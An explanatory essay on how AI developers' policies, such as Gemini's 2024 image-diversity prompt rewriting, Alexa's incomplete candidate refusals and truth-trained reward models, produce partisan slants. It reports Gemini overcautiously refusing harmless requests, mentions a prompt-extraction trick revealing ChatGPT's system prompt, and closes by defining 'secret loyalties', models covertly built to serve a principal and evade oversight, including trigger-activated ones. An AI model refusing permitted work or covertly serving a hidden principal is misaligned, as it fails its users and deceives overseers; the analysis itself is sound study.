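# Deliberate AI policies with unintended partisan effects

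## Google's 2024 image controversy and the question it raises

Companies that build AI systems decide much of how those systems behave, such as which people appear in generated pictures, which questions a chatbot declines and how it handles a disputed subject. These decisions can have a partisan effect, meaning that the system treats the two parties, their candidates or their positions differently, even if the company had no party in mind. People outside the company see only the result and often cannot tell whether it was an accident or a political preference someone built in. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the image generator that Google added to its Gemini chatbot in early 2024.

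### The images and the pause

Google released Gemini's image tool at the beginning of February 2024. Around 20 February, users began posting pictures in which Gemini had drawn popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers as people of varied race and sex. When asked for a German soldier from about 1943, Gemini drew African and Asian people in Wehrmacht uniform, an example highlighted in the New York Times opinion column *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?* (2024). Other users reported that Gemini refused to draw white people at all. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) quoted a former Google engineer who found it "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist.

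On Wednesday 21 February Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, responded publicly to the complaints. He wrote that Google designed its image generation to reflect its worldwide user base and would keep doing so for open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog. He added that historical subjects had "more nuance to them" and needed further tuning. The next morning Google paused all generation of images of people. The company apologised for the results but defended its policy of varying the people in its pictures.

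On 23 February, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave a fuller explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid producing violent or sexually explicit images or depictions of real people, and to work for users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, he explained, may well want to see people of more than one ethnicity, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that. Raghavan said Google had not intended the results and identified two faults. The tuning meant to vary the people in the pictures did not account for requests that "should clearly not show a range", which explains the Vikings. The model also gradually became far more cautious than Google intended, so it misclassified harmless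 requests as sensitive and refused them.

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave a compatible account in early March. Fortune (2024) quoted him saying that the company had "definitely messed up", mostly through "not thorough testing". Both men spoke for a company under attack, and Raghavan's post doesn't include the wording of the diversity rule or any test results from before launch. But on the central point, the post admits, against Google's interest, that the company had told the system to vary people's appearance and had not worked out when it should stop.

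### Where a developer can intervene

An intervention is any deliberate change a developer makes to how a system behaves. Developers can intervene at several stages, starting with the training data, the text or pictures from which a model learns. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT and the DALL·E image generators, encountered a side effect at this stage in 2022, after it removed graphic and explicit pictures from the training data for DALL·E 2. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on the filtered data sometimes produced more images of men and fewer of women than models trained on the original data. The filter's purpose was unrelated to gender balance, and OpenAI developed a correction after noticing the shift.

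Next comes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants. Developers also collect human ratings of a model's answers, which they can use to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. Those scores are then used to train the first model. All of these methods change the numbers inside the network, but none of them produces a written rule that an outsider could read.

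Other interventions leave the trained model unchanged. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's message. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google's AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma* that Dylan Patel of the publication SemiAnalysis had tricked ChatGPT into disclosing its system prompt. The prompt included instructions for images not to give everyone in an occupation the same gender or race, and to "use all different descents with equal probability", a proportion that few real groups of people would match. Prompt rewriting changes or adds to a user's request before it reaches the model that answers it. Filters block a request before the model processes it or a picture after the model generates it. A fixed answer is a reply that the developer writes in advance and the system returns whenever a request touches a listed subject.

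The stage at which a developer shapes a model's behavior affects how easily others can later work out what the developer intended. An instruction in a system prompt has wording, a date and presumably an author, while a reward model may reflect the preferences of many raters who never discussed the question with each other.

### One request through prompt rewriting

A short request leaves most of a picture's details unspecified, and image generators commonly use a language model to fill them in. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, observed this in DALL·E 3, a later OpenAI generator, in March and April 2024. When they typed "generate a banana", the system expanded the request into a paragraph about a ripe, unpeeled banana with a glossy skin on a white background, then generated the image from that paragraph.

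When a prompt asks for people, expanding it can also apply a policy. When the two researchers asked for "a group of rich people", the longer prompt opened with "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people" and added a mansion, evening gowns, designer watches and a setting sun. Slightly fewer than half of the 20 resulting pictures showed some variety of skin tone. When they asked only for "rich people", the expanded prompt did not mention diversity, and the pictures showed almost no variety of skin tone. The rule seemed to depend on the phrase "a group of", which suggests that these triggers could be crude even on everyday requests.

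Now take a request that a Gemini user did make, for an illustration of a 1943 German soldier. The rewriting step looks for any mention of race or gender, finds none, and adds a term such as "South Asian", one of the additions that Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) gave as typical. The image model receives a description of a South Asian soldier in the German army of 1943 and draws one. It has no way of knowing which words came from the user. (The middle step is a reconstruction from press accounts; the request and the kind of picture that came back are on record.)

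The mistake is to treat all prompts that don't mention race or gender the same way. A user who asks for a firefighter leaves out race because any race will do, while one who asks for a Wehrmacht soldier leaves it out because it is obvious from the history. Telling these requests apart takes knowledge of the world, so a test that only searches for words about race and gender can't do it.

Ars Technica suggested that Google could tell the system not to insert diversity when a prompt has a historical subject. That would fix the images of the soldier and the Founding Fathers, but some present-day requests have settled answers too. Baum and Villasenor point out that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should each show the people who live there. The rule might also miss a request for "a pope", which names an office but gives no date.

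### The precedent at OpenAI

OpenAI had faced a similar but smaller controversy two years earlier. It began showing DALL·E 2 to a limited group in April 2022, and critics soon complained that "CEO" usually produced white men while "angry man" produced Black men. In July the company announced a remedy, which *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes as a technique applied "at the system level" when a prompt describes a person without specifying race or gender, "like 'firefighter'". In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely after the change to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. That evaluation measured the effect OpenAI wanted, and a test of that sort would not count historical inaccuracies, such as a racially diverse Viking crew, as errors.

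The phrase "at the system level" was vague, and users worked out the likely mechanism from odd results. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, describes stray words appearing in some DALL·E 2 pictures. This surprised Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, because in his experience generated images rarely contain coherent text unless the prompt does. The natural explanation was that OpenAI had added the words to the prompts. Ars Technica later described the method as the hidden insertion of terms such as "Black", "female" or "Asian".

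According to Ars Technica, the early results were sometimes awkward, but OpenAI was then a small company and few people minded. OpenAI refined its instructions over time, but Albergotti still found DALL·E erratic in both directions when he tested it after the Gemini affair. It drew five white men when he asked for a group of orthopedic surgeons, and refused when he asked for a beautiful white model. Meta, which had tried to correct the same stereotypes as OpenAI and Google, also got pictures it did not want, of racially diverse Founding Fathers.

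### How strong the evidence is for Gemini

Google confirmed the policy, the two faults and the pause, but not the mechanism. Raghavan's post uses the word "tuning" throughout, which usually means fine-tuning, but engineers also use it for any kind of adjustment. The post does not mention rewriting users' requests.

Most of the press concluded, with varying degrees of caution, that Gemini rewrote prompts. Ars Technica wrote that the system "seems to" do so, citing in part a user on X who claimed to have talked Gemini into describing its own workings. That is weak evidence alone, since chatbots can invent such descriptions. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* traced the problem to the step where Gemini reworks a request and passes it to Imagen 2, Google's image model, but added that Google had not confirmed the instructions. Connecticut Public (2024) broadcast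 the claim as fact, in a report for which Google would not provide anyone to interview, and Albergotti relayed the same claim from a Bloomberg article. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* also stated it outright. The same issue advertised a podcast interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would discuss "why Gemini rewrites your prompts to show you more diversity", though the wording was the hosts', not his.

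The most detailed account is *Google's Culture of Fear* by Mike Solana, published in the newsletter Pirate Wires on 4 March 2024. People close to the project told him that Gemini passed every image request to a smaller language model that only rewrote prompts. Google had fine-tuned this model on examples that a third language model had generated by following a "preamble" on diversity several pages long. The rewriting model would turn a request for an auto mechanic into requests for an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench, and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat. The image model then checked the prompts against ordinary safety rules, generated the images, and checked those too.

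Solana's sources are anonymous and his article is a polemic against Google, so its characterizations of the company deserve little weight. The architecture he describes is more credible because it is specific, fits what users saw, and resembles what OpenAI had already done. It would also reconcile the press reports with Google's account, because if the rewriter was itself a fine-tuned model, "tuning" was an accurate, though not very informative, word for what went wrong. Rewriting is by far the most likely explanation for the historical pictures. The cause of the refusals is less clear. Platformer attributed them to rewriting too, whereas Raghavan blamed a general excess of caution. Raghavan's explanation seems to fit better, because changing a prompt more readily explains a wrong picture than a missing one.

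Hassabis said in late February that he hoped to have the feature back within a few weeks, but Google didn't begin restoring images of people until about six months later, at the end of August 2024. They returned together with a newer image model, Imagen 3, and were offered to paying subscribers first. Google has since documented prompt rewriting in its image tools. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a rewriter that is on by default for Imagen 4 and one version of Imagen 3. The rewriter's stated purpose is to add detail and improve quality, so it doesn't prove what Gemini did in early 2024.

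### Two descriptions of the same policy

One view is that Google adopted a reasonable product policy and carried it out badly. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the intervention "wasn't exactly elegant" and that the people responsible had probably lacked the resources to do it properly in the time available. The similar failures at OpenAI and Meta support this view, since they show that such errors can happen without anything peculiar to Google. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the whole industry shares one political outlook.

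The rival explanation is that Google deliberately built a political bias into Gemini, which showed in its pictures. The New York Times column presented both explanations but leaned towards this one, because Gemini's written answers seemed to come from the same "underlying worldview" as its pictures. Users reported that Gemini lectured them on "harmful stereotypes" when they asked for an image in the style of Norman Rockwell, and that it would provide pictures of Lenin but not of Hitler. A June 2024 letter from the Republican U.S. senators Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and J.D. Vance added that the chatbot had declined to say whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler's atrocities did more harm. A rewriter for image prompts cannot explain a text answer. Overcaution might explain that answer, if the model had learned to avoid ranking public figures at all, but it explains the lectures less well.

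In *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, Block and Reingold (2024) reported that several former employees traced the episode to a corporate culture that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of excellence. Solana's sources said that the Gemini team had been warned about "overdiversification" before launch. If that is true, Brin's explanation about testing is incomplete, but it is still unclear whether anyone wanted the pictures that caused the outcry. Solana's article gives mixed evidence on this. By his account, the team was troubled by the images of Black and Asian Nazis, which it thought offensive to people of colour, but much less troubled by the absence of white people. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, had earlier suggested that Google acted out of timidity, because it had long been sensitive to accusations of bias. If so, the company was protecting itself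 rather than advancing anyone's politics.

None of the disputed image requests mentioned a political party, but the controversy became partisan within days, and House Republicans reposted a newspaper cover about the pictures with the caption "Joe Biden's America". It has stayed partisan since: the New York Sun's *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention* quotes Vance, by then vice president, on Google's AI telling Americans that George Washington was Black, and a July 2025 executive order describes the same kind of images. Some critics would say the partisan effect needs no accident to explain it, because a diversity policy is partisan to begin with.

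Google withdrew the feature about a day after the complaints spread, but this is only weak evidence that it never wanted those pictures. Fortune put the resulting fall in the market value of Google's parent company at $90 billion, and a company that had wanted the pictures might have backed down too.

The senators sought better evidence by asking whether Google knew of the problem before release and which decisions had produced the images. Internal records could show both. The text of the diversity preamble would show what its writers were trying to achieve, and prelaunch test results would show what they expected. It would also help to know whether the system altered requests for a Zulu king as readily as requests for a medieval English king.

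A further question is whether the policy was meant to make Gemini serve a specific actor's interests. People who call a bias "deliberate" may mean that a developer set out to help some party or politician, or only that it wanted a certain political result, for no one in particular. Proving the latter would not establish that the developer meant to help a specific actor. Even Solana's hostile account does not identify anyone Gemini was supposed to serve. He describes a company with nobody in charge, and none of the employees he interviewed could name a person responsible for what Gemini had drawn.

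## How a policy that names no party comes to favour one

Most people who called Gemini biased in 2024 were describing how it behaved, but a slanted system does not prove that a particular policy slanted it. The slant may be older than the policy, and the policy may even have reduced it. A partisan effect is therefore a change in the gap between the parties, caused by an intervention. Choose a measure of treatment, such as the share of requests that a chatbot refuses, and write R for its value for Republicans and D for its value for Democrats. Then:

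partisan effect = (R after − D after) − (R before − D before)

Suppose a chatbot refuses 20% of requests to praise Republican politicians and 10% of requests to praise Democrats. The developer decides that the chatbot flatters politicians too much and tightens the rules, so it now refuses 30% of both. The chatbot refuses more of the requests to praise Republicans than it did before, but the gap between the parties has shrunk from 10 points to zero, so the partisan effect is −10 points, in the Republicans' favour. If the refusal rates had instead risen to 40% for Republicans and 30% for Democrats, the partisan effect would have been zero, even though the rate for Republicans would still have been higher.

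The formula is hard to apply. Outsiders seldom have a measurement from before the intervention. Other things, such as the model version or the candidates, also change between the two measurements, and anyone who compares them carelessly will attribute the effects of all these changes to the intervention. The answer also depends on the choice of measure, which matters most when a company enforces a rule that one side breaks more often.

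### Unequal base rates

Imagine a filter that flags accounts for spreading misinformation. The rule behind it is party-blind, meaning that its wording and purpose mention no party, candidate or ideology. Let p be the share of a group's accounts that break the rule. The hit rate is the share of those rule-breakers that the filter catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. Then:

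share flagged = p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

A filter might catch 90% of the accounts that break a rule and wrongly flag 2% of those that don't, with the same rates for both parties. If 10% of one party's accounts break the rule, then in every 1,000 accounts the filter catches 90 of the 100 rule-breakers and wrongly flags 18 of the other 900, so it flags 10.8% of the party's accounts. If 3% of the other party's accounts break the rule, it catches 27 of 30 rule-breakers and wrongly flags about 19 of the other 970, so it flags 4.6%. No accounts were flagged before the filter existed, so its partisan effect is the full gap of 6.2 percentage points.

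Subtracting one group's equation from the other's shows that this gap equals the difference in base rates (7 points) multiplied by the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (0.88). A more accurate filter therefore widens the gap, up to 7 points for a perfect one. With these base rates, the gap disappears only if the filter is useless because it flags rule-breakers and everyone else at the same rate.

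Whether the filter treats the two groups unequally depends on which accounts one counts. Across all accounts, it flags one group more than twice as often as the other. Among accounts that broke the rule, it flags 90% in both groups, so by that measure there is no partisan effect. Among flagged accounts, the group with fewer rule-breakers fares worse, since about 42% of its flagged accounts had not broken the rule, compared with 17% in the other group.

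The same flag rates could also come from a biased filter. If 5% of accounts in both groups broke the rule, but the filter raised false alarms far more often for one group, an outsider would see identical totals:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Different behaviour, same filter** | | |
| Accounts breaking the rule | 10% | 3% |
| Hit rate | 90% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 2% |
| Accounts flagged | 10.8% | 4.6% |
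| **Same behaviour, biased filter** | | |
| Accounts breaking the rule | 5% | 5% |
| Hit rate | 90% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.6% | 0.15% |
| Accounts flagged | 10.8% | 4.6% |

Telling these apart requires measuring behaviour separately from enforcement. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues tried to do this for social media users, not AI models, in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) describes the work. The researchers sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 U.S. election, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

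The researchers also looked at which news sites these users had linked to in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites, and so did groups of ordinary people balanced by party, in case the fact-checkers leaned left. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. The researchers concluded that a neutral policy against misinformation would also have produced a gap, so the gap alone is not evidence of bias. However, MIT Sloan notes that the analysis cannot rule out bias. Site quality is also only a rough measure of whether users broke Twitter's rules, since an unreliable site can publish a true story.

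Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used judgements of individual posts instead. They studied Community Notes, a programme on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write corrections to other people's posts. A note counts as helpful only if users who usually disagree with each other approve of it. Republicans wrote 60% of the posts for which someone proposed a note, and 70% of the posts that received a helpful one, or 2.3 times as many as Democrats. If left-wing users had simply been targeting Republicans, the requirement for agreement should have reduced the imbalance, but it grew. Republicans also did not post more overall. The ratio is less certain than the direction, because it fell to 1.7 when the researchers used only one of their methods for guessing a user's party.

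The same pattern appears when AI systems do the checking. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) examined about 1.67 million requests that X users made to two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, to check whether a post was true. They found that both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Grok's owner, Elon Musk, is unlikely to have had a left-wing motive, since he says that professional fact-checkers are biased against Republicans. But the two chatbots agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, so many of their ratings may be wrong.

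Those errors may not affect the two parties equally. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) note in *From Leniency to Suspicion* that earlier audits found a speaker's party can change a model's judgement of identical content. In their own tests, all seven commercial models they examined were more inclined to call a claim false if the poster had two earlier posts rated false. This is a sensible way to guess, but if one party's supporters have such records more often, their true posts will also face more suspicion, and the assumption of equal false-alarm rates fails.

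### Incomplete coverage

A rule can also apply to only one side because nobody extended it to the other. In early September 2024, a video spread in which Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, declined to give reasons to vote for Donald Trump, saying it could not promote a party or candidate, but gave reasons to vote for Kamala Harris. In one answer to Fox journalists, Alexa praised Harris as "a female of color" with a plan to address racial injustice.

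Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* reported Amazon's explanation. A team at the company wrote fixed answers for sensitive questions. It had written refusals for Trump and Joe Biden but none for Harris, who entered the race when Biden withdrew on 21 July. Amazon said this was because hardly anyone asked about her. From 21 July to 2 September, users asked Alexa 14,000 times for reasons to vote for Trump and 225 times for reasons to vote for Harris. Amazon learned of the problem within an hour of the video appearing and had added a refusal for Harris within two.

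Assume that without fixed answers Alexa would have given reasons for anyone. While the race was between Trump and Biden, Alexa refused both and the policy had no partisan effect on their voters' questions. When Biden withdrew, the gap in refusals went from zero to as much as 100 percentage points without anyone at Amazon changing a word. The principle was party-blind, but Amazon had put it into practice as a list of names, and the list went out of date. (Gemini's rule on diversity similarly lacked the cases where it should not have applied.)

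The details come from one unnamed person familiar with a briefing that Amazon gave to staff of the House Judiciary Committee, so they are Amazon's own account, reported second-hand. Amazon publicly called the answers an error, according to The Express Tribune's *Amazon addresses Alexa's controversial response on voting* (2024). Republicans were not persuaded, and Senator Lindsey Graham told Amazon that the answers suggested its technology was interfering in the election in favour of one candidate, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Graham: Amazon Alexa’s Political Bias Is Election Interference*. Fox Business' *Rep. Jim Jordan requests Amazon briefing over Alexa's Trump censorship* described the request that led to the briefing and reported that some answers varied with the model of speaker.

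The request counts make Amazon's account believable. A team that wrote refusals for the most common questions first would have reached Trump long before Harris, and if the Democrat had attracted more questions, the same practice would have blocked answers about the Democrat first. At about five requests a day, few people probably heard the Harris answer before the video made it famous. The counts are still a poor excuse, because the Democrats' change of candidate was well known and Amazon could have checked two names against the ballot without knowing how often people asked about each. Amazon has since audited the system and, according to the same source, written refusals for all candidates.

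### A training target that correlates with politics

Anyone who could read Alexa's list of fixed answers would have found the gap, but training can produce a slant that is not written down anywhere. When a developer rewards a model for one quality, such as truthfulness, the model may also learn to favour something that goes along with that quality in its data.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested this with reward models, which score other models' answers. To get reward models that had learned only to prefer truth to falsehood, they used three existing datasets, covering scientific facts (SciQ), facts from Wikipedia (FEVER) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), together with about 4,000 simple statements generated with other language models. MIT News' *Study: Some language reward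 models exhibit political bias* gives two examples of the material, the true statement that the British Museum is in London and the false statement that the Danube is the longest river in Africa.

The researchers trained three sizes of an open model, Pythia, on each of the four datasets. They then used the resulting reward models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. One side might hold that the law should require paid family leave, and the other that employers should decide. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements got the higher average score, and the lean was usually greater in larger models. Three existing reward models, trained in the ordinary way on human preferences, also leaned left.

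The lean varied widely by topic. In the researchers' statistical analysis of the truth-trained models, right-leaning statements received rewards 0.23 points lower than left-leaning ones on labour unions, but 0.15 points higher on the death penalty and 0.03 higher on taxes. These figures combine a baseline gap of 0.050 points against right-leaning statements with an adjustment for each topic. Reward scores have no natural unit, so the gaps are most informative when compared across topics. Topics differ by more than the overall lean, so a test set with more questions about crime and fewer about unions might have produced a smaller lean or none.

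Fulay and colleagues tested two mundane explanations for the lean. The first was that the truth datasets contained political content. They searched for political keywords, read the matches, and found that political content made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and under 1% of each of the other datasets. They removed it before training, and the lean still appeared. The second explanation was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for example, a model might penalise the word. To test this, they trained a very simple model that used only short sequences of words. It reproduced the pattern on the generated statements, so style is the most likely cause there, but it did not reproduce the pattern on the other three datasets.

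#### Facts or data

Models may lean left because the facts more often support left-wing positions. Hagendorff (2025) cites this experiment in support of that view in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*. He argues that a model trained to be honest will follow the scientific consensus on matters such as climate change and vaccines, a consensus the far right is more likely to reject. He also argues that training a model to avoid harm favours progressive values. On this view, removing the lean would make models less truthful.

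His argument is plausible for questions of fact, but it does not fit this experiment well. Most of the political statements are about what governments should do, and facts like those about the British Museum don't settle whether paid leave should be compulsory. If scientific consensus were responsible, the truth-trained models should have leaned left most strongly on climate change. Their lean on that topic barely differed from the starting lean, and was much weaker than on labour unions, where there is less consensus.

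The rival explanation is that the lean comes from the text on which the models first trained. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt Hagendorff's view that developers mostly introduce political slant later, when they fine-tune a model. Ceron and colleagues used language models to classify samples from the training data of several open models. They labelled 4.46% of the documents sampled from the Pile, Pythia's training data, as left-leaning and 1.75% as right-leaning. On eight policy issues, the positions that the models expressed strongly matched those common in the training data, and for most models this was true before any fine-tuning.

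The match was weakest for Pythia, which gave so many unusable answers that the correlation was not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues also stress that a correlation does not show that changing the data would change the model. Their work makes the data explanation likely in general, but supports it least for the models that Fulay and colleagues used.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, come closer to showing cause. They compared reward models built on two language model families, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based one favoured "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. When Christian and colleagues trained their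 own reward models with identical data and settings, the difference appeared again and largely survived further training. The result shows that a reward model can keep preferences from its original training that did not come from its new training data. It does not explain a left lean, because the study measured broad values and not party politics.

Fulay and colleagues found that teaching a model to prefer truth does not make it politically even. It is not yet clear that the truth training caused the lean, because they measured the gap in reward scores only after training. A base model produces no reward scores, so they had no earlier gap to compare it with. They also leave open whether training for some other quality would have produced the same lean.

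Measuring a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning would show whether a model that learns to reward truth also learns to reward one side's way of talking. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of a Llama model that separates Republican from Democratic text. Strengthening or removing it changed what the model wrote. AlDahoul and Zaki made a similar measurement for the job of the person who wrote a post. In OLMo-2, an open model, the internal pattern for a low-status job at first pointed partly away from the pattern for falsehood, so the model was slightly lenient towards people with such jobs. Fine-tuning on example conversations removed this opposition between the patterns and made the model slightly suspicious of them instead. A second model trained with the same published recipe also became more suspicious, but Meta's own fine-tuning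 of that second model's base did not have this effect. The change was under one percentage point, and there is no sign that the recipe's designers wanted it. The same comparison could be made with party in place of occupation.

For now, the data explanation seems stronger for this experiment, mainly because the lean shows up on questions that facts can't settle. In factual disputes, a gap between parties can instead come from unequal base rates. If a model marks down false claims about vaccines and one party's supporters make more of them, it will mark down that party's supporters more often, and closing the gap would mean accepting more false claims.

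### Personalisation

In the cases so far, the slant has been the same for every user, but a chatbot that adapts to its users can slant its answers in opposite directions for different people. ChatGPT's memory feature draws on a person's earlier conversations, and its stated purpose is unrelated to elections. In the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested how the feature affected political answers.

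The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races: Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. A browser extension submitted the same political questions from each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers were generated with memory on.

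This design fits the formula for a partisan effect unusually well. The rating compares the treatment of the two parties, the answers with memory off serve as the "before", and the user and the question stay the same. Asking everything twice also shows how much the answers vary by chance. Any constant lean in a judge cancels out when one rating is subtracted from the other.

With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, or a little under a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Turning memory on moved 19% of answers at least a point closer to the user's party and 14% at least a point further away. Democrats' answers moved by 0.11 standard deviations and Republicans' by 0.08, although the Republican figure was not statistically significant on its own. The tone towards each candidate didn't change, nor did the political lean of the websites cited, so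 the researchers suspect that the difference lies in what the answers emphasised. One sign of this, which did not depend on the AI judges, was the order in which answers named the candidates. For Democratic users, turning memory on cut the share of answers that named the Republican first from 56% to 48%.

This slant favours neither party overall, because the shifts for Democrats and Republicans nearly cancel. An audit that averaged over all users would therefore find almost nothing, and one that used a fresh account would miss the effect entirely. But whether the shifts cancel depends on who uses the product. According to *@Grok Is This True?*, Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for fact-checks, while Democrats were much more likely to ask Perplexity. If people choose chatbots along party lines in this way, a feature that shifts answers towards each user's politics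 would make each company's answers lean towards the party most of its users support.

Princeton CITP repeated the exercise with 167 users about a week after the election. The shift towards the user's party was slightly smaller, at 0.08 standard deviations, and no longer met the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The researchers warn that both sets of results are preliminary and may change. With effects this small, the direction of the shift is more believable than its exact size.

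Before the election, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. When the researchers repeated the study afterwards, they put those questions in the past tense, asking whom the user should have voted for, and ChatGPT named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers. Most of these recommendations favoured Democrats. Half came with memory on and half with it off, so memory does not explain the increase.

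The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT was reacting to the date or to the grammar, but either would fit a safeguard written for upcoming votes. Such a safeguard would be incomplete, as Alexa's was when it missed a name, because it would leave out past votes. The tilt towards Democrats could also have arisen without anyone preferring them. Each question named a priority, such as the cost of childcare or corporate corruption, and asked which candidate suited it. Once ChatGPT was willing to choose, the party it named would depend partly on which priorities the researchers asked about.

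## What makes a slant a loyalty to someone

All the slants described so far could have arisen without anyone wanting to help a particular politician or party. Some researchers in AI security worry about the opposite case, in which someone builds a model to serve one person, company or government and keeps quiet about it. They call this a secret loyalty and call the actor the model serves its principal.

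### The definition

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, describe a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, without anyone disclosing this to the model's operators, auditors or users. Their examples of a principal include a hostile state and an executive at an AI company. That wording comes from the paper's abstract and does not mention intent. A summary published by a research organisation, Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that someone must have "intentionally caused" the model to advance the actor's interests. Together they give four conditions:

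- Someone intentionally caused the behaviour.
- The behaviour advances someone's interests.
- That someone is a specific actor.
- Nobody has disclosed it to the people who run, audit or use the system.

Whether Alexa was secretly loyal to Kamala Harris in 2024 depends on whether the definition requires intent. Read literally, the abstract's definition includes Alexa, because for about six weeks its answers favoured her and Amazon had told nobody. Amazon says no one planned this, so a definition that requires intent would exclude it. Kwon and colleagues probably didn't mean to include such cases, since their abstract describes secret loyalties as "designed to evade" oversight, which implies that someone intended them.

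The version that requires intent is harder to apply, because it takes evidence about a system's makers as well as its answers. Intent still matters in practice, because an accidental slant only needs repair, while a planted one means that somebody with access to the system misused it and may have done so elsewhere. Someone must also have intended to help the principal, not just to adopt a rule that happened to help.

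Forethought also describes two ways secret loyalties vary. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty operates. A narrow loyalty activates only on a trigger the attacker chose, such as a password, while a broad one has the model continually evaluate whether a situation offers a chance to help its principal. Action breadth is the range of actions the model may take, from one fixed action to anything it predicts would help.

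Someone could secretly make two models loyal to the same senator in different ways. One adds a flattering sentence whenever a request contains her name. The other, while helping a journalist with a story about the state budget, notices an opportunity and steers him towards her rival's expenses. Kwon and colleagues' definition covers both models, although only the second needs to understand what is good for the senator. The first would add its sentence even to a story in which flattery made her look ridiculous, so its loyalty consists entirely in its maker's purpose.

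### Gemini and the missing principal

Google adopted Gemini's diversity policy deliberately and did not show users the rule, but no one has shown that Google intended it to benefit a specific actor. It is also unclear who benefited. Gemini's pictures of Black Vikings did not obviously help the Democrats, and Republicans made political use of them.

Google itself is an awkward candidate for the principal. If Stratechery was right that Google acted out of fear of being accused of bias, then the company deliberately caused the behaviour to protect a specific actor, itself, and did not tell its users. Read strictly, that meets all four conditions. But almost any cautious rule in a commercial chatbot would meet them too, and a definition that broad would be of little use. A better reading is that Google had no need to disclose this, because users already expect a company's product to protect the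 company. A company that protects its reputation also isn't working for a party, even if its caution annoys one party more than the other.

### Parties, movements and ideologies

A party organisation could be a principal. The Democratic National Committee, for example, has officers, a budget and candidates. It can win or lose, and it can say what it wants. A movement is a more doubtful case, because its supporters often disagree about its aims and nobody has the authority to decide them. An ideology is not an actor and has no interests of its own, although its believers do.

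The difference between serving a party and promoting an ideology shows when the party changes its position. Republican leaders mostly favoured free trade for decades, then turned towards tariffs under Trump. A chatbot built to serve the party would have changed its position too, whereas one built to promote free trade would have started criticising the party. Scandals can also show the difference, because loyalty to a candidate's party gives a chatbot a reason to play down the candidate's affair, while a belief in low taxes does not.

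Most political questions do not offer such a test. A chatbot loyal to the Republican Party and one committed to conservative ideas would probably give much the same answers about abortion or gun control.

A party can also benefit from a system that does not serve it, as the Democrats did from Alexa's outdated list of refusals. If the Republicans had replaced Trump instead, the same list would have favoured the new Republican.

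Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to favour progressive positions because he thinks they are right. He intends a political outcome, and the Democrats may gain from it, but he has not made the chatbot serve them. If he gives a chatbot the same training because he wants the Democrats to win, he has made it serve the party, even though it has learned only the positions and could answer every question exactly as the first one would.

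### Bias as a mild form of attack

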